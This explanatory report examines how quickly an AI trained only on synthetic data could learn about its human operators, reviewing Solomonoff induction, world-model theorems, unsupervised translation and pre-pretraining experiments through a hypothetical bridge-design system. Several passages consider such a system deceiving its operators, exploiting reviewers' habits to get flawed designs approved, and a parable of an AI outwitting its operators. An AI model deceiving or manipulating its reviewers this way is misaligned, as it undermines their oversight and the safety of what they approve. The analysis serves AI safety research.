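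Much later, the humans recognise creatures in the pictures, study their psychology and persuade them to provide access to the alien internet. The aliens think so slowly that, for them, only three days pass between first trying to talk to the humans and being defeated. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for its operators.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal Bayesian mind watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit, because a mind cannot expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, which is another form of the doubling rule. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people achieve.

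A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The physicist took the claim to mean that a few frames would make the right theory of gravity probable, which is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but acknowledged that other readings are possible.

On this account, the first frames reveal a great deal. One frame rules out every world that couldn't have produced it. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the shift in its markings suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple's speed is changing. After that, each new frame quickly becomes less informative, and the twenty-first adds little to the first twenty.

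But no number of such frames would single out Newton's law of gravity, let alone Einstein's. Constant downward acceleration also fits a camera aboard an accelerating spaceship, a ground that exerts the same force on everything, or an unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Two apples in view would also count against it, because they fall side by side without visibly moving together. The attraction between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure such a force.

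Yudkowsky's claim is about which theories are on the learner's list, while titotal's is about which of them the learner could pick out using the data. General relativity has short equations, so a broad enough prior would include it early. However, almost none of the millions of raw bits in the frames help to choose between theories of gravity, so the theory would stay far down the list even with more computing power.

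The footbridge system faces the same difficulty with its reviewers. Eleven rejections of complicated drafts could come from a reviewer who dislikes clutter, a factory that stocks few parts or a fault in the checking software, and more rejections of the same kind won't show which. But unlike someone watching an apple, the system writes the drafts, so it can change the number of parts and hold everything else fixed, which is the isolation of variables that titotal considers essential to science.

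The system may not need the right explanation. To catch a falling apple, it is enough to know that apples accelerate at a constant rate, and to get a draft approved, it is enough to know that drafts with more than a dozen kinds of part fail. Some forms of influence would require more. To tell an operator a convincing lie, the system would probably need to know what the operator believes, and verdicts alone might leave that as uncertain as the webcam footage leaves the law of gravity.

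The scientists in the story also have knowledge that a system trained without human data would lack. They have never met an alien, but they have lived among other minds and can consult evolutionary psychologists. When objects in the picture start making signs, they recognise an attempt to teach them the word "rock". A system trained only on theorems might give that explanation very little weight.

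### When the learner can only approximate

An ideal learner checks every explanation on its list. This is feasible for 2^20 operator types, since a computer can easily make a million predictions per verdict. But if the models take a million bits to describe, the list has around 2^1,000,000 entries, too many for any computer to check. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, though Solomonoff still thought it could serve as a "gold standard" for judging practical methods.

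Practical systems approximate the ideal learner, and researchers have trained networks to imitate Solomonoff's mixture on generated data. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines what happens to the guarantee when the imitation is imperfect. Suppose a learner's total log loss, averaged over its training environments, is within η bits of the ideal. In an environment with starting weight w, the ideal learner's total squared prediction error is at most of order log(1/w), while the approximate learner's is at most of order log(1/w) + η/w. The paper also proves that the extra term is unavoidable in the worst case. If w is 2^−20 and η is only 0.01 bits, the first term is 20 and the second is more than 10,000.

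The worst case arises from sequences of observations that are rare in training. Li and Teng imagine a learner that predicts well until it sees one such sequence, then guesses at random. Training barely penalises this flaw because the sequence almost never occurs. But in an environment where it always occurs, the learner will keep guessing for thousands of observations.

People could be unlike anything that a system trained without human data has encountered. After three weeks of contradictory verdicts from two reviewers, an ideal learner would already have worked out that there were two of them, but the system might still make useless predictions. This is a reason to expect real systems to need far more data than the worked cases suggest.

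It isn't a reason to rely on their slowness. Li and Teng also show that the extra error is only of order η when averaged over environments, weighted by their share of training. A worst-case construction also doesn't show how a typical network behaves. Their results support fine-tuning on neglected tasks to reduce such errors, and a team that lets its own verdicts update the weights may be doing this unintentionally.

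### Why a competent agent must contain a model of its environment

A different approach is to infer from an agent's performance what it must already have learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind for a simplified setting. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. In each state the agent chooses among at least two actions, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

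The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in order, sometimes with a choice of routes. Richens and colleagues assume that it is competent: for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They then prove that anyone who can observe its choices can recover the environment's transition probabilities from those choices alone. If a transition has true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

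√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 30% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when n is 101, and at most about 2 points when n is 1,001. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. In the footbridge example, the agent could aim for at most r approvals out of the next n drafts of some kind, or for more than r, and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. As r rises from zero to n, the agent switches from the second goal to the first near the typical number of approvals. Dividing the value of r at the switch by n gives an estimate of the approval rate, even if the agent has no explicit record of that rate.

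Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The method assumes competent agents, but theirs failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

When people's responses are part of the environment, an agent that reliably achieves long goals involving approvals and replies must contain information about how people respond. This makes Shah's tension between usefulness and ignorance precise, at least under the theorem's assumptions. An agent trained without human data could not be competent at these goals on its first day of use. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn an adequate model in advance will have to learn partly while in use, at a speed limited by how fast it can interact. The theorem gives no rate for that learning.

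Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent can be optimal at goals that end with its next action even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. A footbridge system that treats each draft as a separate job might therefore need to know much less about its reviewers than one that plans a year of approvals. It would still have to know which draft is most likely to pass, and if people decide that, this knowledge is a crude model of people. Under the theorem, competent agents can also remain ignorant of rare events, such as how a reviewer would react to discovering a deception.

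The assumption that every state is visible is a poor fit for people, because nobody can see a reviewer's suspicion or boredom. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments with hidden states and to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. But Cifuentes points out that an agent may be optimal without knowing the hidden states when its goals refer only to what it can observe. An approval is observable, so an agent could pursue approvals with a good model of what reviewers do but no model of what they think.

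People also break the assumption that the probabilities never change. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how other agents make the world seem unstable, because simple prediction treats changes in their behaviour as noise. For example, a reviewer may become stricter after a bad draft. Counting the reviewer's memory as part of the environment would make the probabilities fixed again, but would add another hidden state.

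### Reading a language without a dictionary

The estimate of 830 messages assumed that the system could read what its operators wrote. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) analyses when a learner can translate an unknown language without any parallel text, meaning passages that it has in both languages. The work was motivated by sperm whale communication, but its framework makes few assumptions about who is speaking.

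The learner has a sample of messages, a set of candidate translators and a prior that scores how plausible any translation sounds. It chooses the translator whose output scores highest overall. A wrong translator may produce a few sensible sentences, but over enough messages it should also produce nonsense.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a few sentences in Welsh and English about which sea creatures eat which. The Welsh word "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does the same, so the two probably match. "Eog" appears beside "siarc" as "salmon" does beside "sharks", which suggests that "eog" means "salmon". The learner can use the pattern of facts to translate words it has never seen explained.

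In their first mathematical model, words are points in a network and facts are links between them. With 99% probability, the learner's error rate is at most of order

log n/(α²d) + (1/α)√(r log n/m).

Here r is the number of words in the unknown language, n the number in the known one, m the number of messages and d the average number of facts per word. The common ground α measures, from zero to one, how far the facts in the two languages agree. More messages shrink the second term but not the first, which falls only if the languages contain more facts per word or share more common ground. If the common ground halves, the learner needs four times as many facts per word to keep the first term the same.

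The second model assumes no linguistic structure, only that the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", tends to be absent from both languages. The error grows with the number of bits needed to describe the translator. It shrinks as the common ground increases and as the number of messages rises, up to the size of the language. In both models, richer languages are easier to translate. Experiments on artificial languages, including one with about ten words, agreed with the theory.

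The guarantees assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. They also leave out the computing time needed to find the best translator, so they show only that a large enough set of messages contains the answer.

For the footbridge system, the prior would come from training. The system and its operators would have numbers, loads and shapes in common, so engineering vocabulary should be the easiest to learn. It would have little basis for judging whether "the client is nervous about the river" is a plausible thing to say. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a whale's remark about its sonar might translate into English only as "something about echolocation", and the system might end up with similar placeholders for human feelings. These could still be useful. If messages containing the word for "nervous" usually come before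 requests for extra tests, the system could predict the requests without having learned what nervousness is.

In one respect, the system would have an easier task than the learner in the theory, because its messages would arrive with designs and verdicts. A complaint about too many kinds of part, for example, would come with a draft that has nineteen kinds, which is a strong clue to what the complaint means. Operators who give reasons in prose would therefore also be teaching the system to read.

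The footbridge system's operators might find it hard to tell how well it had learned. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that two parties might communicate through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Similarly, the system could answer its operators fluently and predict their replies while misunderstanding much of what they meant, so a smooth exchange would be weak evidence about which facts about people it had learned.

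## Models trained only on generated data, tested on human data

Several groups have trained networks only on generated data, then given them human-made data as input while keeping the weights fixed. These experiments come closest to testing what an AI would learn about its operators, though none was designed to do so. If a network that has never seen English gets better at predicting English as it reads, it must be learning from what it reads.

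Most of the experiments feed data in as bytes, which can each take 256 values. A network with no information about the next byte gives each value a probability of 1/256 and has a log loss of 8 bits per byte. A loss that falls over the course of the input is direct evidence of in-context learning. The average loss over the whole input is harder to interpret, because it reflects both what the network learned from the input and what it had already learned in training.

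### Random programs

The later work on sequences builds on *Learning Universal Predictors*, by Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024). They wanted networks that approximate Solomonoff induction, so they needed training data from as many kinds of computable process as possible. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and recorded up to 256 symbols of its output. They trained the networks to predict each symbol from the ones before it, without giving them the programs. The networks could do well only by inferring from the early symbols what kind of program was running.

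Larger networks predicted better, but all the networks did worse on the outputs of longer programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues then took networks trained on these outputs and tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, showed a small gain in accuracy.

All of these tests used generated data, so the results don't cover any of the four kinds of knowledge about people: that agents exist outside the task, general facts about humans, facts about particular operators, and how to influence them. Grau-Moya and colleagues also gave a reason to expect slow progress towards such knowledge. Language models learn from books, code and conversations that people wrote, and this data suits the tasks people want done. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance of drawing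 one that does is negligible.

Their transformers also predicted badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on sequences of 256. A system trained only on short sequences might likewise be unable to use a long record of its operators, even if the record contained everything it needed.

### Noise passed through random networks

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, took the step to human-made data. He generated his training data with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The procedure has four steps:

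1. Fill a store with sequences of 512 characters. Half of them repeat a single character and the rest are random.
2. Create an LSTM with random weights, give it some sequences from the store, and have it write a new sequence in response to each.
3. Put the new sequences back in the store, replace a few with fresh noise, and repeat with a new LSTM.
4. Meanwhile, train a transformer to predict the next character in sequences drawn from the store.

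Because the sequences return to the store, later LSTMs add patterns to the output of earlier ones. The characters that are common in one sequence don't help predict which will be common in the next, but in almost any sequence, a character that has been common so far will probably stay common. The transformer can learn expectations like this without learning anything about a particular source.

Bloem's human-made test data were Wikipedia, a German book from 1901, the compressed code of a JavaScript library and the source code of the Linux operating system. He took 10,000 passages of 512 characters from each and scored only the prediction of the last character, so he measured performance at the end of the context but not how it changed along the way. The transformer beat chance, which is 8 bits per character, on all four sources.

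Bloem also compared the transformer with a Markov model, which counts how often each character has followed the previous few characters in the same passage. He tuned the Markov model separately for each dataset, but the transformer still did substantially better on the human-made data. The transformer did worse than the Markov model on most of his artificial tests, though, and failed to solve some with very simple rules, such as six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. This is possibly because many loose statistical expectations help to predict human text, whereas predicting the reversed bits requires one exact rule.

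Larger transformers predicted the human-made data better. The gains levelled off slightly, which Bloem thought might be due to the short context of 512 characters. At about six characters a word, that is some 85 words of English, less than half of a 200-word message in the earlier estimate. A passage that short can show which letters and short words recur, but it contains little about its writer. Bloem's result therefore shows learning from human text, but not any of the four kinds of knowledge about people.

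He also tested updating the weights on human data, by taking a transformer trained on about 20 million generated sequences and training it further on either Wikipedia or Linux code. It reached roughly the same final performance as a transformer that started from random weights, but about a million training sequences sooner. At 512 characters each, that is about half a billion fewer characters, not counting the 20 million generated sequences. The pre-trained transformer also kept most of its ability on other kinds of data after the further training.

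For the footbridge system, the saving would matter only if its weights changed in use. Half a billion characters is far more than one team would write, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster the system would learn from a few hundred messages. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) finds that the benefit of such preparation shrinks as the amount of human text grows, which suggests that it matters most when human text is scarce.

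### A generator that learns what to teach

Few random programs produce anything a network can learn from. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two networks together from random weights. A generator writes programs in a minimal language similar to the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used, and a learner tries to predict the bytes those programs print.

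The difficulty is deciding which programs deserve a reward. If the generator earned a reward whenever the learner predicted badly, it could simply write programs that print random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program when its output would push the learner's weights along the line of their recent movement. If θₑ stands for the learner's weights in round e, and g for the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss on this output fastest), the reward is

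|g · P(θₑ/₂ − θₑ)|,

where θₑ/₂ stands for the weights halfway through training so far and P scales each weight's contribution by the current size of its training steps. A program that the learner has already mastered gives a gradient near zero. Random bytes give a gradient that points in no consistent direction. The reward is large only when there is something left to learn and it resembles what the learner has recently managed to learn.

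By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these in 164 million programs drawn at random from the same language.

They tested the learner on web text, computer code, formal proofs, 40 well-known classical melodies, recordings of spoken words and photographs, as well as human DNA. For their smallest model, with one million parameters, they reported these average losses in bits per byte:

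| Test data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Formal proofs | 7.39 | 3.38 |
| Classical melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The random bytes are a check, since no predictor can get a loss below 8 bits on them. The DNA uses only eight symbols, so a network that had learned only this would have a loss of 3 bits, almost exactly the result after training on random programs.

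The same caution applies to the figure for web text. A predictor that knew only how often each character occurs in English would have a loss of about 5 bits, so the small learner, at 5.34, had learned little more than roughly which characters are common. Cowsik and colleagues also averaged the loss over each passage, so their figures don't separate the start of a passage from its end. They compared self-play with other kinds of generated data rather than with ordinary compression programs.

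Their main finding concerns larger models and more training. For each dataset, the best loss they could obtain with an amount of computation C followed the curve

L = E + A × C^(−b),

where E is a floor that more computation can't lower. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times the computation reduces the part of the loss above the floor by about a quarter. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. For C code and formal proofs, self-play had the lower exponent, at 0.116 and 0.129 against 0.17 for both in models trained directly on such data.

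A similar exponent doesn't imply a similar loss, because the loss levels off at different values. Cowsik and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing universal structure, such as copying and nesting, from contingent information, such as English vocabulary or the facts of a particular world. Self-play can supply more and more universal structure but no contingent information, which they say has to come from interaction with that world. For the footbridge system, that interaction would happen in deployment. Its operators would supply the facts, and self-play would have made it better at learning them.

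One of their experiments shows this kind of learning within a single input. The learner received pairs of bytes, each followed by the pair's sum, with 256 subtracted from totals of 256 or more. It first predicted common bytes, then copies of earlier ones. After several confident mistakes, its predictions became much less certain. After about four examples it could predict the lower half of the sum's bits, and by eight examples the upper half as well. Models trained on random programs or randomly generated grammars did not learn the full set of such tasks.

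The footbridge system would need this sort of ability to discover that a reviewer rejects designs with more than a dozen kinds of part. But the sums always followed their rule, and a reviewer who is tired or distracted might not. The experiment with sums shows a skill that would help in learning about people, and the web-text results show only a little learning about how people write. Neither shows any of the four kinds of knowledge. The largest of these models had fewer than 25 million parameters and read at most 4,096 bytes at a time, so a larger system might learn much more.

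### A million bytes of Wikipedia

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) use the longest input so far. Their transformer has about 300 million parameters and can read roughly a million bytes at once. They trained it on 150 billion bytes of generated data and no text in any real language.

Each training sequence comes from a new random system. A system has between eight and 32 variables, and random equations determine how they affect one another from step to step. At each step, a program records whether each of eight variables is above or below zero and combines the eight results into one byte. Any others stay hidden and act as the system's memory. Some change only every few steps, or as rarely as every 64, which creates long-range patterns in the bytes. The transformer never sees the same system twice, so it has to infer how each one behaves from the earlier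 bytes in the sequence.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then gave the transformer Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. In every language, the loss fell steadily from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. Part of the spread arises because computers usually store an English letter in one byte but a Chinese character in three, so a lower loss per byte doesn't mean that the transformer had learned Chinese better.

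The steady fall with fixed weights is the clearest evidence so far that a network trained without human data can learn a good deal about human language in context. But it needed a lot of text. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, or 1,000 of the 200-word messages in the earlier estimate, which a team sending ten a day would take 100 days to write. Even then, the transformer predicted Wikipedia less well than modern language models do.

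Compression programs provide another comparison, because a program that predicts data well can also store it in less space. Gzip mainly exploits repeated strings, while PPMd predicts each character from the several before it. On passages of about half a million bytes, the transformer averaged 1.54 bits per byte for source code, compared with 1.82 for PPMd and 2.40 for gzip. It averaged 2.63 bits for piano performances, compared with 2.99 and 3.93, and 4.18 for recorded speech, compared with 4.90 and 6.35. The transformer therefore used regularities in human-made data beyond repetition and short character patterns. This comparison did not include Wikipedia.

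Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also tested how well the transformer learned the meaning of numerals. After 8,192 examples, it could tell which of two three-digit numbers was larger 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. A footbridge team that reviewed five drafts every working day would need more than six years to provide that many examples. A reviewer's preferences could be easier to learn than the order of numbers, and a rough guess would take fewer examples. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every simple rule is quick to learn.

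Wikipedia contains many general facts about humans. After 200,000 words, a transformer might have learned that people's dates of death usually follow their dates of birth by less than a century. We can't tell from the fall in loss whether it did, since better prediction of spelling, grammar and stock phrases could account for the whole improvement. Wikipedia also has many authors, so this test would provide little evidence about whether the transformer could learn one author's habits.

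### Human choices in the training

In all three experiments on human data, some information about that data influenced the training. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose their generator's settings by how well the trained model transferred to natural language. Bloem tuned his settings partly on separate portions of the human-made sources he tested on. Cowsik and colleagues used web text and DNA to choose theirs, and acknowledged that this leaked a limited amount of information.

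If designers try 1,000 settings and keep the best one, their choice conveys at most log2 1,000, or about ten, bits of information about the test data. That is too little to encode the vocabulary of English, but enough to pick out a generator whose sequences happen to prepare a network for English. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich went further and designed their random systems to resemble natural text statistically, for example in how often common and rare symbols occur.

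A developer who wanted to keep an AI ignorant of people would have no reason to do this, and might deliberately choose training data unlike language. These experiments may therefore overstate how quickly a system trained on mathematics or physics would learn from human text. But mathematics may prepare a model for language better than it appears to. Cowsik and colleagues trained models on randomly generated grammars, which build long expressions out of nested shorter ones, and these models predicted text and code better than the self-play models did. Formal proofs also consist of nested expressions, so training on them could help a theorem prover learn language even if its developer didn't intend that.

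### Tables in which each row is a person

TabPFN is a transformer that fills in a missing column of a table. It comes closer to knowledge about people, because the rows of a table can be people. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced it and described a later version in *Nature* in 2025. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich took their general method from it. TabPFN's training and use proceed as follows:

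1. A program draws a random causal model, which is a set of variables with random equations by which some of them determine others.
2. The program runs the model many times with random noise. Each run produces one row of a table, with one variable serving as the outcome.
3. The program hides the outcome in some of the rows. The transformer receives the whole table and gives a probability for each hidden outcome.
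4. Training adjusts the transformer's weights to reduce its log loss, then moves on to tables from new causal models.
5. In use, someone gives the transformer a real table in which some rows have known outcomes. It predicts the missing ones from those rows, with its weights fixed.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a group of table models trained only on synthetic tables. Some models related to TabPFN, such as RealTabPFN, train on real tables, so their results are not evidence about training without human data.

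The method works very well. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 prediction tasks on real tables. The developers' technical report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), says their strongest version, which uses extra computation when it predicts, beat every model outside the TabPFN family on this benchmark by more than 200 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of head-to-head comparisons. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) claimed a new best result on the same benchmark. These scores pool all 51 tasks, so they measure skill with real tables in general rather than with tables about people.

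A small credit table with invented figures illustrates what such a model learns. A lender has records of 100 past borrowers. Twenty had missed a payment, and nine of them later defaulted. Of the other 80, four defaulted. A new applicant has also missed a payment.

One explanation is that missed payments have nothing to do with default, so that everyone faces the same risk. Another is that people who have missed a payment face a different risk from people who haven't. If every possible rate of default is equally likely at the start, the probability of a particular record with k defaults among n people is

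1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If the risks differ, the probability of the whole table is the product of this expression for 9 defaults among 20 people and for 4 among 80. If everyone faces the same risk, it is the expression for 13 defaults among 100. The first figure is about 1,600 times the second. A predictor that began with equal confidence in both explanations would now be almost certain that the risks differ, and would put the new applicant's risk at about 45% instead of 14%.

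Training pushes TabPFN's predictions towards the result of a calculation like this one over a vast range of causal models, though TabPFN doesn't carry out the calculation explicitly. From 100 rows, it could learn that people who miss payments are more likely to default, and perhaps that this link is weaker for people with high incomes.

The model would not learn that the rows describe people. If someone replaced "missed payments" with "surface cracks" and "default" with "collapse", a version that uses only the numbers would make the same predictions. It would have no information about whether a borrower missed a payment through illness or forgetfulness, or how the borrower would react to a stern letter. It would lose even the link between missed payments and default if the lender removed the rows.

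TabPFN can therefore infer general facts about humans, at least about the population in its table, but only as relationships between numbers. It could infer facts about particular operators in the same way. The footbridge team's records, for example, could form a table with a row for each past draft and columns for the number of kinds of part, the span length, the reviewer and the verdict. TabPFN could then link a thirteenth kind of part to rejection by the same calculation that linked missed payments to default. No result on the benchmark tests this directly, but it is an ordinary task for a table model.

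The model would not learn from either table that agents exist or how to influence them, but another program could still use its predictions to influence them. For example, the program could generate 1,000 versions of a flawed design, use TabPFN to predict which one the reviewer was most likely to approve, and submit that version. Together, the two programs would exploit the reviewer's habits, though neither would represent the reviewer as a person.

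Such a table already reflects human decisions. Someone decided that missed payments were worth recording, gave each borrower a row and marked which column to predict. The footbridge system would receive a stream of requests, drafts and verdicts, and would have to discover that the reviewer's identity matters. TabPFN's success shows how quickly a network can learn once people have chosen and organized the data.

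### Predicting what people write and knowing what they think

A network that can predict Wikipedia text when given part of it already has the weakest kind of model of people, because writing is human behavior. The safety argument is mostly about stronger models of people, such as one that can predict what a reviewer believes and which mistakes the reviewer will miss.

Average loss is a poor measure of whether a network has such knowledge. Suppose a record of a million bytes has 1,000 places where the next word depends on somebody's mistaken belief, and that knowing about the belief would save three bits at each. The total saving would be 3,000 bits, or 0.003 bits per byte. A network could gain or lose this ability without a noticeable change in a loss of around 2 bits per byte.

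A better test would borrow from psychologists' studies of whether children understand that someone can hold a false belief. The input could be a long project log in which a survey gives a river's depth as three metres. While one reviewer is away for a week, a correction changes the figure to five. A network that tracks people's beliefs should predict "three" when that reviewer next mentions the depth, and "five" when a colleague who saw the correction does. The experimenters would score only that word, and they would vary how people received or missed the news so that the network could not pass by using a simple rule about absences.

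The transformer that learned from a million bytes of Wikipedia could take such a test now, because its weights are public and its input can hold hundreds of practice examples. If it passed, a network trained without human data would have learned from text alone to track what individual people believe. Failure would be weak evidence about larger systems, because results on human data improved with scale both for Bloem and for Cowsik and colleagues.

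## Whether synthetic training speeds later learning from human text

The networks in those experiments kept their weights fixed, but a developer might periodically retrain a deployed system on its logs or its operators' verdicts. How much human data this would take depends partly on whether the system's earlier training on generated data helps it learn faster.

Engineers have studied such head starts because good text is running short and they want to need less of it. In a method called pre-pretraining, they train a network to predict generated sequences, then train it on ordinary text. A baseline network starts from random weights and trains only on the text. The synthetic phase has helped if the first network predicts new text better than the baseline, or matches it after training on less text. Bloem's saving of about a million training sequences came from a comparison like this.

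These studies count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Between the two phases, engineers usually discard the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, and keep only the inner layers, because the generated symbols have no counterparts in English.

### Three studies that found a head start

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated their data from grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small network with random weights sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Each sequence has its own random network, so a transformer can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from earlier ones. Lee and colleagues threw away sequences that gzip could shrink to half their size or less, since these were too simple.

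They trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million of these tokens, and then on between 4 and 98 billion tokens of web text, mathematics or code. The main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next token. In one test on web text, the synthetic phase lowered the perplexity of a 1.6-billion-parameter model from 14.66 to 13.82, a reduction of about 0.09 bits per token. The largest model ended with a perplexity 6% below its baseline's. It reached the baseline's final perplexity with about 63% as many tokens, including the synthetic ones.

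Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. After the synthetic phase, the models had 22 times as many attention heads of one useful kind as models with random weights. When a token recurs, these heads attend to what followed it last time. A system could also use this ability to pick up an operator's habits, although Lee and colleagues tested it only on random sequences.

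Simpler data can also help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic exercises such as sorting a list, merging two lists or removing duplicates. After 2.1 million tokens of these exercises, a model with 124 million parameters needed 45% less web text to match a baseline trained on 655 million tokens of it, a reduction of about 295 million tokens. The reductions were 33% for computer code and 14% for written mathematics problems. In separate tests on small algorithmic tasks, the benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each exercise.

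In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on less text, using English, Dutch and Chinese collections of 99 to 138 million tokens each. With the best kinds of first-phase data, the model reached the baseline's final loss using about 60% as many tokens as the baseline used, counting both phases.

But the most helpful data were piano music and sentences from an artificial grammar that Veitsman and colleagues had derived from newspaper text. Both contain traces of people, so neither would belong in training without human data. Cellular automata with 16 states helped somewhat less. Even random numbers helped a little. Veitsman and colleagues thought this might mean that a simple change to the starting weights could improve the baseline.

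### Why a fourth study disagreed

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026) tested this possibility by repeating one of Lee and colleagues' experiments. With the original settings, the synthetic phase lowered the perplexity of a 400-million-parameter model by 5.4%. But the embeddings started with random values about fifty times larger than those in the rest of the network. When the researchers reduced them to the same scale, the baseline improved by 9.0%, and the synthetic phase no longer made a noticeable difference. In this experiment, the synthetic phase had mostly made up for a poor choice of starting weights.

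The researchers did not look for the best amount of synthetic data under the new settings. Lee and colleagues also report that their method beats a baseline whose starting weights imitate simple statistics of trained networks. Imitating those statistics is different from shrinking the embeddings, so this result doesn't answer the objection.

The studies also account for the computation used in the synthetic phase differently. Lee and colleagues added a synthetic phase to training on the full amount of text. In its main experiments, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* holds total computation fixed, so training on synthetic data leaves less computation for text. Under that rule, the synthetic phase never produced significantly better predictions of text, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the baseline had to train on them repeatedly. The result was the same for a model with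 881 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens.

This result matters to a developer deciding how to spend a computing budget, but much less to the footbridge team, whose system has already had its synthetic training. The team needs to know how much such a system would learn from a given amount of human text, so the relevant comparison is the one that adds synthetic training to the same amount of human text.

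In that comparison, part of the benefit remains. The researchers trained a 336-million-parameter model on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text, and tried three ways of setting the starting weights. A synthetic phase still beat the best baseline at 50 and 100 million tokens, which they describe as similar to the amount of language a person may learn from, but not at 1 billion.

The savings Veitsman and colleagues found fit this pattern, because their three collections contained about 350 million tokens in total. They also initialized their embeddings at the smaller scale, so that flaw can't explain their result. Jiang and colleagues used 655 million tokens of web text, which is between the sizes at which *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found a benefit and the sizes at which it found none. Some of their 45% saving might disappear against a stronger baseline.

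### What later training erases

A head start could also fade because the network forgets what it learned from the synthetic data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* tested models on that data throughout their later training on text. Their predictions of it began to worsen as soon as the training on text started. The same happened with models trained first on computer code, which shares many words with ordinary text.

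A model might lose its skill at predicting grids but keep a more general habit, such as looking for a hidden rule. The researchers doubt this because the models also got worse at code, but they did not test for such habits directly. When they instead made synthetic data 5% of every training batch, the models kept their skill and continued to improve, but the mixing did not reliably make them better at predicting text.

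If the developer retrained the footbridge team's system only on its operators' messages, the system might forget some of what it had learned about designing bridges. The developer would therefore have good reason to keep mixing the original theorems and simulations into the training data, which would also preserve any skill at finding rules that the system had learned from them. If the weights never change in use, this forgetting can't happen, and the system keeps whatever ability to learn in context it had at release.

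### How much text a deployment could supply

Suppose a team sends the system ten messages a day, as in the earlier estimate, and each is 200 words long. At 1.3 tokens a word, that is 2,600 tokens a day. The developer might retrain the system on this team's messages alone or pool them with those of similar teams, for 1,000 teams in total. These volumes are assumptions.

| Period | One team | 1,000 teams |
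|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,600 tokens | 2.6 million tokens |
| Month of 30 days | 78,000 tokens | 78 million tokens |
| Year | 950,000 tokens | 950 million tokens |

One team would need about 53 years to supply 50 million tokens, the smallest amount of text in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. The paper cites earlier work in which up to four passes over a text were almost as good as new text, so training on the same messages several times would help, but the team would still need 13 years. Jiang and colleagues found that a synthetic phase also helped with only 15 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, but the team would need almost 16 years to supply that much text.

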